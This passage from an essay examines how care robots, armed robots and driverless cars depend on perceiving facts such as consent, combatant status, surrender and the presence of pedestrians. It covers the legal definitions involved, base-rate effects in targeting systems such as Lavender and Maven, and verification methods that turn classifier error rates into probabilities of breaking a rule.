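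The philosopher John Searle described institutional facts like this one with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper counts as money in a system of trade, and putting a paper in a box counts as voting in an election. In the restaurant, X is the movement of the guest's arms, Y is permission to take his coat, and C is the custom of the place. A camera can detect X and perhaps some clues to C, such as tablecloths, but the robot has to learn from people that X counts as Y.

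Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, built a formal framework around these links. It describes a social practice, which they call an institution, separately from the place where it happens:

- The *institution* consists of roles, actions, artifacts and norms. In football, these include goalkeeper, attack, goal and "a goalkeeper must defend its goal".
- The *domain* lists the actual agents, objects and behaviours, which of those behaviours each agent can carry out, and properties that change over time, such as an object's position.
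- The *grounding* links the two. If children play in a meadow, it can link Tom to "goalkeeper", two trees to "goal" and kicking to "attack".

The same norms can govern children in a meadow or robots at a tournament, with only the grounding changed. A norm's meaning is the set of all possible histories of the domain that satisfy it. A program verifies what happened by checking whether the actual history is in every norm's set.

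For the care robot, the roles could be "resident" and "helper" and the actions "consent" and "lift". The grounding might link nodding to "consent" and raising the robot's arms to "lift". The obvious norm, that the resident consents before the helper lifts her, would not be enough, because the framework's sample definition of "before" requires only that, if both actions happen, they happen in that order. A robot that lifted a resident who never consented would satisfy the norm. Adding the framework's "must" would oblige her to consent, which is worse. The builders would need to define a new term, such as "only after", which the framework allows.

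Tomic and colleagues also require a check that the grounding is workable, which means that each agent can do what its role obliges it to do and that the right number of agents fill each role. This check would catch a goalkeeper who could not block a ball, but it would miss a bad link between nodding and consent, because a resident who nods whenever anyone speaks to her is able to nod.

In the football example, the children agree on the links themselves. The program receives this grounding as an input when it verifies a history. Tomic and colleagues treat working out the grounding from observation as a separate problem, which they call "recognition", and concentrate on verification. Their framework is still useful to a nursing home because it puts the links in one place where staff and residents can inspect them. Someone could then object to counting a nod as Mrs. Jones's consent, because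 she nods at everything.

### Consent as a data record

Recent proposals make the robot's record of consent more detailed. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, discusses robots that pass tasks to one another. For example, a patient agrees that a robot nurse may help with "daily care". The nurse has a pharmacy robot deliver her medicine, and the pharmacy robot has a bedside robot give it to her. Hours later, the bedside robot has no information about what the patient agreed to or how she felt about it.

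Haklidir would store each consent as a list of six items:

C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩

H is the person, A the permitted actions, S the permitted places or parts of the body, T how long the consent lasts, E any exclusions, and P whether one robot may pass the permission to another, which is no by default. For example, a resident's record could permit the robot to support her under the arms until noon but exclude touching her left shoulder.

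The system also calculates a risk score from how irreversible the action is, how old the consent is, how many robots it has passed through and how ambiguous the consent was. In Haklidir's example, giving medicine scores 0.495, which exceeds the limit of 0.45, so the robot has to ask again. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can go ahead. Physical contact with a vulnerable person requires fresh consent whatever the score. The weights and the limit are illustrative, and Haklidir says setting them for real uses would take empirical work.

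This would stop a robot from treating an old or vague "yes" as permission for anything. But the record is accurate only if the system correctly turns speech and gestures into the six items. Haklidir assigns that step to language-understanding software and does not test it. If the software records "not the left shoulder" as "the left shoulder", every later check will enforce the mistake.

In current trials, people can obtain consent before the robot does anything. The healthy older adults in *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) gave informed consent and knew they could withdraw at any time. That suits a short experiment, but a nursing home robot may need consent from the same person for several lifts a day. A resident who is asked before each lift may start saying "yes" just to stop the questions.

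## What would it have to detect to tell a combatant from a civilian?

An armed robot would have to work out who is a combatant from its sensors and whatever records its army holds. Unlike a care robot, which can ask a resident again when it is unclear whether she has agreed, an armed robot can rarely question the people it might attack, and a fighter would have good reason to lie to it.

### Who counts as a civilian

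The main legal text is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. It defines civilians as everyone who does not belong to a side's armed forces, to certain militias, or to a population that spontaneously takes up arms against an invader. In case of doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian. The United States and Israel are not parties to the treaty, but Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes that this definition of civilians reflects customary law, which generally binds states even if they have not joined a treaty.

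Membership of the armed forces is a role. Soldiers have to distinguish themselves from civilians, usually with a uniform, but neither taking off a uniform nor putting on a camouflage jacket changes whether someone is a soldier. An army cook is a combatant even if she never fires a weapon.

The ICRC's online definition, *Civilian person*, says that in a war between a government and rebels, a civilian is anyone who belongs neither to the state's forces nor to an organised armed group. Because rebel groups seldom have consistent uniforms or identity cards, Melzer counts people as members only if they have a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves preparing, commanding or carrying out attacks. The group's recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians, and its cooks presumably do too.

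Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". On Melzer's reading, a farmer who goes out one night to plant a bomb loses protection on the way there, while planting it and on the way home, and then regains it. A rebel with a continuous combat function has no such protection until he gives up the role, even when he is asleep, though a heat-sensing camera would show no difference between him and the farmer asleep at home afterwards.

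### Taking a direct part

The Protocol does not define "a direct part". After five expert meetings between 2003 and 2008, the ICRC published a test with three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

- *Threshold of harm*: the act is likely to damage a side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people or things with legal protection from attack.
- *Direct causation*: the act would cause this harm in one step, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that would.
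- *Belligerent nexus*: the purpose of the act is to cause the harm in support of one side and against another.

The table shows what each legal category depends on, with pairs of cases that a drone's camera might not tell apart.

| Legal category | Depends on | Cases that could look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a state's forces | Role, often shown by appearance | A soldier out of uniform; a civilian |
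| Continuous combat function | Role over time | A rebel fighter; the rebels' accountant |
| Threshold of harm | Conduct and its likely effects | Cutting a cable that supplies an army base; cutting one that supplies only a village |
| Direct causation | Conduct and its place in an operation | Driving ammunition to a firing position; driving it to a port |
| Belligerent nexus | Purpose of the act | Civilians who block a road to delay troops; refugees who block it as they flee |
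| Surrender | Intention, expressed through conduct | Sincere surrender; a trick |
| Wounded | Physical condition | An unconscious soldier; one pretending |

Appearance is only evidence for these categories and never settles them.

Melzer bases belligerent nexus on the objective purpose of the act, because the experts agreed almost unanimously that nobody can reliably determine a person's motives in the middle of a military operation. Even a child, or a civilian forced by fighters to take part, may lose protection. But a driver who doesn't know that his truck contains a remote-controlled bomb keeps his protection, so what a person knows can still matter. A woman who shoots at marauding soldiers to stop them from looting her house also keeps her protection, although a robot would detect a person firing at troops.

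The experts disagreed about some cases, such as whether people who build homemade bombs in a workshop are taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's test is also not binding. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts it with the approach in the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual. Two allied armies could therefore agree on every fact in the same video and still disagree about whether they may attack the man in it.

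### Can a programmer write the definition down?

Sharkey argues that nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could use. A computer can carry out any procedure specified in enough detail, but the Geneva Conventions of 1949 rely on common sense, and the 1977 Protocol defines civilians only by what they are not. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013) repeats the argument and adds that people also dispute who counts as a combatant.

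A programmer can write the negative definition of a civilian in one line, as "civilian(x) if not combatant(x)". In the programming language Prolog, that line makes the program treat x as a civilian whenever it cannot prove that x is a combatant, which is close to the Protocol's rule about doubt. Determining whether combatant(x) is true is harder, because belonging to a force and acting under its command are institutional facts. A camera cannot detect them directly, and a database entry about them may be old or wrong.

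Machine learning weakens Sharkey's argument in one respect, because classifiers learn from labelled examples and can recognise cats without a complete definition of a cat. But people can check a cat label by looking at the picture, while to label a man as a fighter they have to know what he did and for whom, and they may never find out.

Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggests that a robot might rely on a proxy, identifying enemy troops as human-sized heat sources very close to something that reflects radar like a gun. This proxy would wrongly count a farmer with a rifle as an enemy soldier and miss an unarmed lookout at an ambush, who is directly participating in hostilities under the ICRC's test.

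### Recognising surrender

An attacker may have to spare even a person who is certainly a combatant. The Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too badly wounded or sick to defend himself, as long as he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. The rule applies if the attacker recognised the person's condition or should have recognised it in the circumstances. Another article protects people parachuting from an aircraft in distress but not airborne troops, so a robot could not distinguish them by detecting a parachute alone.

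Sparrow grants that robots can already tell a tank from a civilian truck, and argues that surrender is a much harder problem. The robot has to recognise what people are doing, for example that they have dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands. The signals also vary between countries and types of unit, and the two sides may understand them differently. Sparrow therefore thinks that recognising surrender means recognising three intentions:

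- to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control
- to signal this to the enemy
- to make the signal so clear that it would be negligent or unreasonable to miss it

Soldiers sometimes fake surrender. The Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Lawyers call this perfidy. If a robot spared everyone with raised hands, soldiers could raise their hands whenever it approached and start fighting again once it had left. But a robot that ignored signals from a unit that had already tricked it might kill soldiers who were really surrendering.

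Some surrenders are ambiguous even if everyone is honest. A flying robot probably cannot take prisoners. Sparrow suggests that soldiers who surrender to one, with no human unit nearby to take them into custody, may rightfully rejoin the war after a reasonable time. Their enemies might mistake this for perfidy and stop trusting any surrender to a robot.

One proposed remedy is a surrender beacon, a radio device that would replace hard-to-interpret gestures with an internationally agreed signal that a machine can easily detect. Sparrow thinks ships and aircraft could carry beacons but insurgents almost certainly would not. Beacons would also solve the problem only if armies stopped recognising every other way of surrendering to a robot, and then a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender to a robot.

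Sparrow is more hopeful about robots confined to particular kinds of warfare. Tank crews who surrender typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the tank, and a robot might learn to recognise these signs. The problem is hardest with infantry and irregular fighters in cities or jungle.

### When fighters are rare

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. It examines 1,000 people in a town, of whom 20 are fighters. It flags 19 of the fighters, but it also flags 49 of the 980 civilians. Only 19 of the 68 people it flags, or 28%, are fighters.

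In general, the share of flagged people who are fighters is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *s* is the share of fighters the classifier flags, and *f* is the share of civilians it flags. If half of the 1,000 people were fighters, as might happen near a front line, the same classifier would flag 475 fighters and 25 civilians, and 95% of the people it flagged would be fighters. To do as well in the town while still flagging 19 fighters, it could wrongly flag only one of the 980 civilians. Its error rate for civilians would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

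Under the Protocol's rule about doubt, an army could hardly justify attacking someone in the town because of the flag alone, since he is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter. The law doesn't specify a percentage at which doubt ends, so whoever sets the threshold has to choose one.

Confidence scores can mislead in the same way. If a classifier has learned from equal numbers of fighters and civilians, a score of 0.95 may be an accurate probability for that mixture, but in the town it would correspond to a probability of only about 28%. The ethical governor's thresholds would therefore need to depend on where the robot was. Repeated scans of the town would make matters worse if each scan produced new errors.

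### Systems that nominate targets

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on an Israeli system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people. They also said the army checked a sample of several hundred marked people, found the system about 90% accurate in identifying links to Hamas, and then approved its widespread use. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

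The 90% figure describes the people the system had marked, so it corresponds to the 28% in the town example, not the 95%. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Even the other 90% may have included civilians, because someone can be linked to Hamas without having a continuous combat function. One source said that the people who trained Lavender used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If so, they decided the legal question of who counts as a combatant when they labelled the data.

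The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot inspect the system or the accuracy check, so the figures depend on what the officers said.

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to detect people and vehicles in images from drones and other sources. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the casualty monitor Airwars and The Intercept, describes a 2019 strike in the Syrian village of Barisha. During a raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on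 their way home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

If this account is right, the classifier correctly identified a vehicle. The mistake was treating its occupants as a threat, which the label "vehicle" could not justify.

An American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children (Erfan, 2026). The article's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes too far, because according to the coverage it cites, Pentagon investigators also blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts.

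A Chinese-language report that relays American coverage, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), explains why the error was not corrected. The site had been listed as a military facility years earlier, but satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform, to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

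Nothing in this account shows that the software chose the school. But anyone who relied on the main database would have believed that the target was military, so the strike complied with the rule given that belief, but not given the facts. The Protocol requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a school is not in military use. That presumption could not protect this school because the planners did not know it was there.

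In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress wanted the investigation made public. As of 20 September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. At a hearing in Washington that month, critics warned that AI may select targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

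### Better than soldiers?

Arkin replies to such worries that soldiers make terrible mistakes too, so a robot needs only to do better than they do. He is optimistic partly because a robot feels no fear. If robots made fewer mistakes in the same job, replacing soldiers with them would save lives, and waiting for a perfect robot would let avoidable deaths continue.

Sparrow distinguishes three standards that a robot might have to meet in recognising surrender. The first, which Arkin defends for targeting in general, is to do as well as soldiers actually do. The second is to do as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort. The third is near-perfect accuracy. Sparrow thinks people who judge actions by their consequences should accept the first, because a robot that met it would reduce the evils of war. But soldiers are sometimes negligent, and some do not try to find out whether an enemy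 has surrendered, so people who believe that surrendering soldiers have a right to reasonable care should insist on at least the second.

A fair test of Arkin's claim would give soldiers and machines the same scenes, information and time, using cases where investigators later established who everyone was. It would count attacks on civilians separately from missed fighters, and would include the wounded, people who surrender and people who pretend to. The share of fighters in the scenes would have to match the share in the place where the army planned to use the robot. The test should also include soldiers assisted by a classifier, since an army could choose that instead of full autonomy.

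Comparing soldiers and robots on recorded scenes would still leave out how each can get more information. A soldier can shout a warning or question someone, and a robot can wait longer for better evidence because its army can accept losing it.

Casualty counts are a poor substitute for such a test. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Airwars' figures for alleged American strikes in Somalia. Airwars recorded 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52, so the larger number of strikes does not fully explain the increase in deaths.

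However, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia, where strikes had previously required near certainty, an "area of active hostilities". The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures do not support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they also cannot show that it made them more dangerous.

### Objects that are military by nature

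In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest, for example by limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature. That phrase comes from the Protocol, which defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use" and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, while a house might qualify by its use if soldiers were firing from it.

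This proposal avoids the hardest predicates. The robot would not have to decide whether a man was a rebel or a rebel's accountant. It could instead look for shapes, sounds or radio signals that few civilian objects share. Sparrow points out that in submarine warfare there may be no civilian targets to confuse with military ones. But a robot that relied on these signs would be of little use against insurgents without heavy weapons.

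Restricting a robot to targets such as radars and tanks can still endanger the people in or near them. The Israeli Harpy is a flying weapon that searches for radar signals and dives at any radar its database does not list as friendly. Sharkey objects that it would treat a radar on a school roof the same as one at an anti-aircraft site. A tank may contain a crew that has surrendered. John Canning, an early American advocate of restricting robots' targets, suggested aiming at the enemy's weapons instead of the people using them, but Sparrow replies that a shot powerful enough to disable a tank's gun could also kill the crew.

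The robot would also need to know what an object was being used for. If the patriots in Fuller's example had put a tank on the pedestal instead of a truck, a classifier could correctly identify it as a tank, but destroying it would give an attacker no military advantage.

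## How do classification errors turn into broken rules?

Any classifier for "person", "consent" or "combatant" will sometimes be wrong. The error rate that engineers usually report is not the rate at which the robot will break its rule, because some errors only make the robot too cautious. Others make it do what the rule forbids, while its records show no violation.

### Two traces of the same morning

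A run of the care robot is a sequence of world states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Applying the true labelling function L* to each state gives the true trace, a list of the statements that held at each moment. Applying the robot's estimate L̂ gives the believed trace. Let φ be the rule G ¬(p ∧ h ∧ ¬c), which forbids holding a person who does not consent. The robot complies by belief if

L̂(s₀), L̂(s₁), L̂(s₂), … ⊨ φ

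and in fact if

L\*(s₀), L\*(s₁), L\*(s₂), … ⊨ φ

where ⊨ means "satisfies". One wrong label can separate the two. Take the resident whose "no" the speech recogniser turns into "go on". When the robot lifts her, L\* gives {p, h}, which breaks the rule, and L̂ gives {p, h, c}, which does not.

If, on a second morning, she really did say "go on" and meant it, the robot's believed trace would be identical to the first morning's. So would the logs and any explanation generated from them, such as "lifted resident 4 because she consented". A proof that the robot always believes it is complying, like those of Dennis and colleagues, would cover both mornings. Something odd in a believed trace, such as a person vanishing for a tenth of a second, can arouse suspicion, but this trace contains nothing odd. An investigator would need an independent record, such as the original audio, to distinguish the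 two mornings.

The direction of an error matters as much as its frequency. Imagine two speech classifiers, each tested on 50 agreements and 50 refusals, and each 96% accurate. The first labels four agreements as refusals, so four residents stay in their chairs longer than they wanted. The second labels four refusals as agreements, so the robot lifts four residents against their will.

### From a confusion matrix to a probability

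A confusion matrix keeps these errors apart, because it gives, for each true class, how often the classifier assigns each label. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, found a way to turn such a matrix into the probability that a machine satisfies its rule. In their example, a car approaches a stretch of sidewalk that has a pedestrian on it, some other object, or nothing. They illustrate the method with this matrix:

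| Label assigned | Truly a pedestrian | Truly another object | Truly empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

They divide the road into 65 cells and put the sidewalk beside cell 57. Their rule, written in temporal logic, requires the car to stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and forbids it to stop there otherwise. The rule also forbids stopping at any earlier cell.

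At each time step, the classifier outputs a label and the controller treats it as true. If the label is "pedestrian", the controller activates a braking program meant to stop the car at cell 56. If it is "other object", the car slows to one cell per step and keeps going, and if it is "empty", the car accelerates to its maximum speed. The car can change its speed by only one unit per step.

The calculation then goes as follows:

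1. Fix what is really on the sidewalk, for example a pedestrian, and list every combination of position and speed the car could have.
2. For each combination, work out what the controller would do next under each of the three labels.
3. Give each move the probability of the label that triggers it, taken from the matrix column for the true class. If two labels trigger the same move, add their probabilities.
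4. Use a model-checking program to compute the probability that the car's whole path satisfies the rule.

In symbols, the probability of moving from state s₁ to state s₂ is

Pr(s₁, s₂) = Σ C(y, x)

where x is the true class, C(y, x) is the matrix entry for label y, and the sum runs over the labels that make the controller choose this move. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state.

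One case is simple enough to work out by hand. A car starts at the first cell with a speed of 10. Slowing down by one unit at every step, it covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells and comes to rest at cell 56. It therefore has no step to spare. During the first nine steps, "pedestrian" and "other object" both slow the car, and together they have a probability of 12/15. At the last step, only "pedestrian" will stop it. The probability of stopping is

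(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089

The paper prints this as 0.895, with the decimal point in the wrong place. With a classifier that recognises two pedestrians in three, the car stops correctly for about one in eleven. Slower cars do much better. If the maximum speed is 1, only the last label matters, and the car stops 67% of the time.

In this example, how much harm an error does also depends on the controller. Labelling the pedestrian "other object" does no harm during the first nine steps, because the car brakes anyway, but if she is labelled "empty" even once, the car will be going too fast to stop in time.

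### Why higher recall can break the rule more often

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the classifier labels "pedestrian", and precision is the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are right. Engineers can usually raise one only by lowering the other. When people's lives are at stake, they tend to favour recall. For example, *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) treats recall as more critical than precision for vulnerable road users, because a missed detection is worse than a false one.

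Badithela and colleagues found that with higher recall and lower precision, their car was more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop when nobody was there, which the second part of the rule forbids. They concluded that maximising either measure alone could not satisfy every part of the rule.

Their formulas allow a small worked example. In the matrices they construct, the chance of labelling a sidewalk without a pedestrian "pedestrian" is

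½ × recall × (1/precision − 1)

where precision assumes that the three kinds of scene are equally common. Take a car with a maximum speed of 1, so that one label decides whether it stops. With a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 0.9, it misses 30% of pedestrians and makes a needless stop about 4% of the time when there is none. With a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6, it misses only 10% of pedestrians but makes a needless stop 30% of the time. If one approach in ten involves a pedestrian, the first car breaks its rule on 6.5% of approaches and the second on 28%.

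Most people would probably still choose the second car, because driving past a waiting pedestrian is much worse than stopping for nobody. A single probability of breaking the rule gives both violations the same weight. Badithela and colleagues instead calculate a separate probability for each true scene, which is more useful because we can then decide how much each kind of violation matters. Needless caution can hurt people too, since a care robot that often hears refusals when there are none will leave residents stuck in their chairs.

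Researchers have also tried to design measures that account for the consequences of errors. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compares standard accuracy scores with "planner-centric" ones, which are based on what the car's planning software would do if given the true positions of all the objects. These scores give little weight to errors that wouldn't change the plan.

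### Errors on exceptions

Suppose a driverless car must "stop if there is a pedestrian" and "not stop unless there is a pedestrian". In the first instruction, a pedestrian is the main condition, so the car breaks the rule if it misses one and drives on. The second treats a pedestrian as an exception, and the car breaks it by stopping for a pedestrian who isn't there.

A care robot's rule might have an exception for emergencies:

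G ¬(p ∧ h ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬e)

Here e means that there is an emergency. If the robot mistakes a quiet afternoon for an emergency, the formula permits it to take hold of anyone, even if it has correctly recognised a person and heard her say "no". Missing a real emergency is also dangerous, because the robot may let her fall. Making the person detector more sensitive makes the robot more cautious about whom it touches, but doing the same to the emergency detector weakens the residents' protection.

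Exceptions are also usually rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber real cases, as they did in the example of fighters in a town. One emergency label may suspend several rules at once, including those on consent, privacy and speed, and the log will then record a justification for breaking each one.

### Many encounters, many conditions

Small error rates accumulate. If a detector misses a person in 2% of encounters, the chance of at least one miss in 50 independent encounters is

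1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Errors also accumulate across a rule's conditions. If a rule has four conditions and the robot judges each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all four right 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. In the other 19% of cases it misjudges at least one condition, though this doesn't always lead it to break the rule.

Both calculations assume that errors are independent, so one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, the chance that the robot gets all four conditions right could be anywhere from 80%, if its errors never coincide, to 95%, if they always do. The chance of at least one miss in the 50 encounters could be anywhere from 2% to 100%, although the expected number of misses is one regardless.

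Suppose the detector always misses the same 2% of residents, perhaps those who sit under blankets, and never misses anyone else. If a robot encounters one randomly chosen resident 50 times, it has only a 2% chance of ever missing her, but if she is in that 2%, it will miss her every time. The average miss rate is the same as before, but all the errors now affect the same few people.

Errors can also share a cause, such as poor light. A detector with a miss rate of 0.5% on day shifts and 8% on night shifts averages 2% if one shift in five is at night. Over 50 encounters, the chance of at least one miss is about 22% on a day shift and 98% on a night shift, if errors within each shift are independent. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) deals with this by building a separate model of perception for each environmental condition.

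Correlation between errors can help or hurt, depending on how many labels have to be right. The Markov chain draws a new label independently at every step. If the fast car instead received the same label at all ten steps, it would stop for the pedestrian 67% of the time rather than 9%. A robot that halts for good the first time it detects a person would need only one correct label. Given ten chances at the same detection rate, it would almost certainly halt (99.998%) if the errors were independent, but only 67% of the time if the detector kept missing the person for the same reason, such as a dark coat.

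Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a camera that misses someone in one frame will often miss them in the next. Asking for consent twice has the same weakness. If a robot mishears 2% of refusals as agreement, asking again could reduce this to 0.04% if the errors are independent, but it will barely help if the resident's accent causes them.

### From labels to real detectors

The 2021 method assumed that the classifier performs equally well at any distance and that the scene does not change. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) removed the first assumption by using a separate matrix for each ten-metre band of distance. It also introduced matrices whose classes are the statements the planner uses, such as "there is a pedestrian". If five people are waiting at a crosswalk, the car needs to detect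 only one of them in order to stop.

In a test on street scenes from a public dataset, an existing detector, YOLOv3, found 31 of the 152 pedestrians within ten metres and missed the other 121 altogether. Even with a maximum speed of 1, the car satisfied its rule only about 20% of the time. The detector was likely to do poorly, since it used a single camera and its developers had trained it on different images. The calculation also ignored tracking, which combines evidence from successive frames. In a separate analysis with randomly generated matrices, the car satisfied its rule almost every time when the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians.

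Other researchers have applied confusion matrices to an aircraft steering itself along a taxiway, using 11,108 test samples (*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, 2023). But every number in such a matrix is only an estimate, and safety predictions based on these estimates can be badly wrong, as Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues showed in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025). In a driving simulator, their car approached a parked Toyota Prius at 20 metres per second, braked only when a newer detector, YOLO11, recognised it, and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. They then used 181,000 images from separate runs to predict the car's chance of avoiding a crash. When they used a single estimated detection rate for each band of distances, the predicted range never contained the true probability, however wide they made the bands.

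Their remedy replaces each single rate with an interval. They calculate a confidence interval for each band, then widen it to allow for detection varying within the band. The resulting predicted ranges contained the true probability for every band width they tried, although wide bands gave very wide ranges. They prove that the ranges will contain the true value with high probability, provided they have not underestimated how much detection varies within a band.

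A moving scene is harder, because the truth can change between one label and the next. Badithela and colleagues left this for later work, and the Prius in Cleaveland's work was parked. A care robot has to handle such changes, because a resident can withdraw her consent while the robot is lifting her. The labels also depend on where the robot is used. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a step that checks whether guarantees calculated from sample runs still hold where the machine will operate.

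### Contracts between perception and control

Engineers can also work backwards from a rule to the perception it requires. They can do this with assume-guarantee contracts, each of which pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about its output. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that computes the contract for a missing part from the contracts for the whole system and its existing parts, an operation called the quotient.

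They applied it to the car and pedestrian. The whole system had to satisfy the pedestrian rule with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk, from 1 to 10. The controller guaranteed a probability of at least 1.58t − 0.622, where t is the share of pedestrians detected, as long as t was at least 0.6. Combining the two gives the contract for the detector:

t ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d, and t ≥ 0.6

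The detector must therefore find about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and 70% at a distance of 5. The perception team can test these targets, unlike a requirement to "detect pedestrians accurately". But the targets are only as useful as the guarantee they are based on. At a distance of 10, the guaranteed probability of satisfying the rule is at least zero, which any system would meet.

Other contracts limit the size of errors instead of their frequency. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a "perception contract", which assigns to each true state a set of outputs that must include whatever the perception software produces. If the controller is safe for every output in the set, errors within the set cannot make the system unsafe.

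In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) combine different kinds of contract for a simulated emergency brake. They prove that the controller always brakes when the car is "perceived to be too close" to the one ahead, which is compliance by belief. A second contract, on the accuracy of the distance estimate, connects this to the real distance. The estimate is the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar may overestimate the distance to a narrow car, and the laser may underestimate distance in rain or snow. If both fail at once, the median is the camera's reading, which is roughly right. If two sensors failed in the same direction, the median would be wrong too.

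Vin and colleagues assumed that the radar and laser meet their manufacturers' specifications, which covered 35% of the simulated scenes, and tested the rest. If that assumption is correct, they could guarantee a safe distance with a probability of at least 94.59% after eight hours, compared with 91.55% from testing the car as a whole.

The controller can also make perception worse, a problem that shows up in contracts but not in a confusion matrix. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, study a simulated warehouse robot that must stay 0.40 metres from a worker crossing its path. Its position reports are accurate only while the robot turns slowly enough for the camera image and laser scan to line up. A controller that swerves to avoid the worker can therefore make the reports it relies on inaccurate. Similarly, a care robot could start its motors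 while a resident is still answering, and the noise could drown out her "no".

The reports can also be up to 0.40 seconds old. A worker walking towards the robot at one metre per second covers the required gap in that time, so the reported distance can satisfy the rule when the true distance does not. Damera and colleagues compute a requirement for the controller that includes a limit on how fast it may turn, and add a safety margin for old and inaccurate reports. They also prove that some unsafe controllers pass any number of tests that use ideal stand-ins for the other components, because an ideal stand-in never gives a late or wrong report.

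They therefore judge controllers by the true positions in full simulations. A controller they wrote themselves met its requirement in all 30 runs. If *N* independent runs produce no violation, their formula limits the chance of a violation per run to at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), with 95% confidence. For 30 runs, that limit is 9.5%. Getting it below 2% would take 149 runs without a violation, and a 2% failure rate gives a 64% chance of at least one failure in 50 encounters.

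## What happened when working systems misread the facts a rule depended on?

Engineers can use a classifier's error rates to estimate how often a machine will break a rule. Accident investigators instead start with a broken rule and search the machine's records for whatever it wrongly treated as true. Their reports cover two driverless-car accidents and a series of school bus violations, and the AI company Anthropic has published a similar analysis of its own language models. The cars' traffic and engineering rules were narrower than a principle like "do no harm", but people still depended on them for their safety.

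### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on its investigation, lists the labels the software gave her before the crash.

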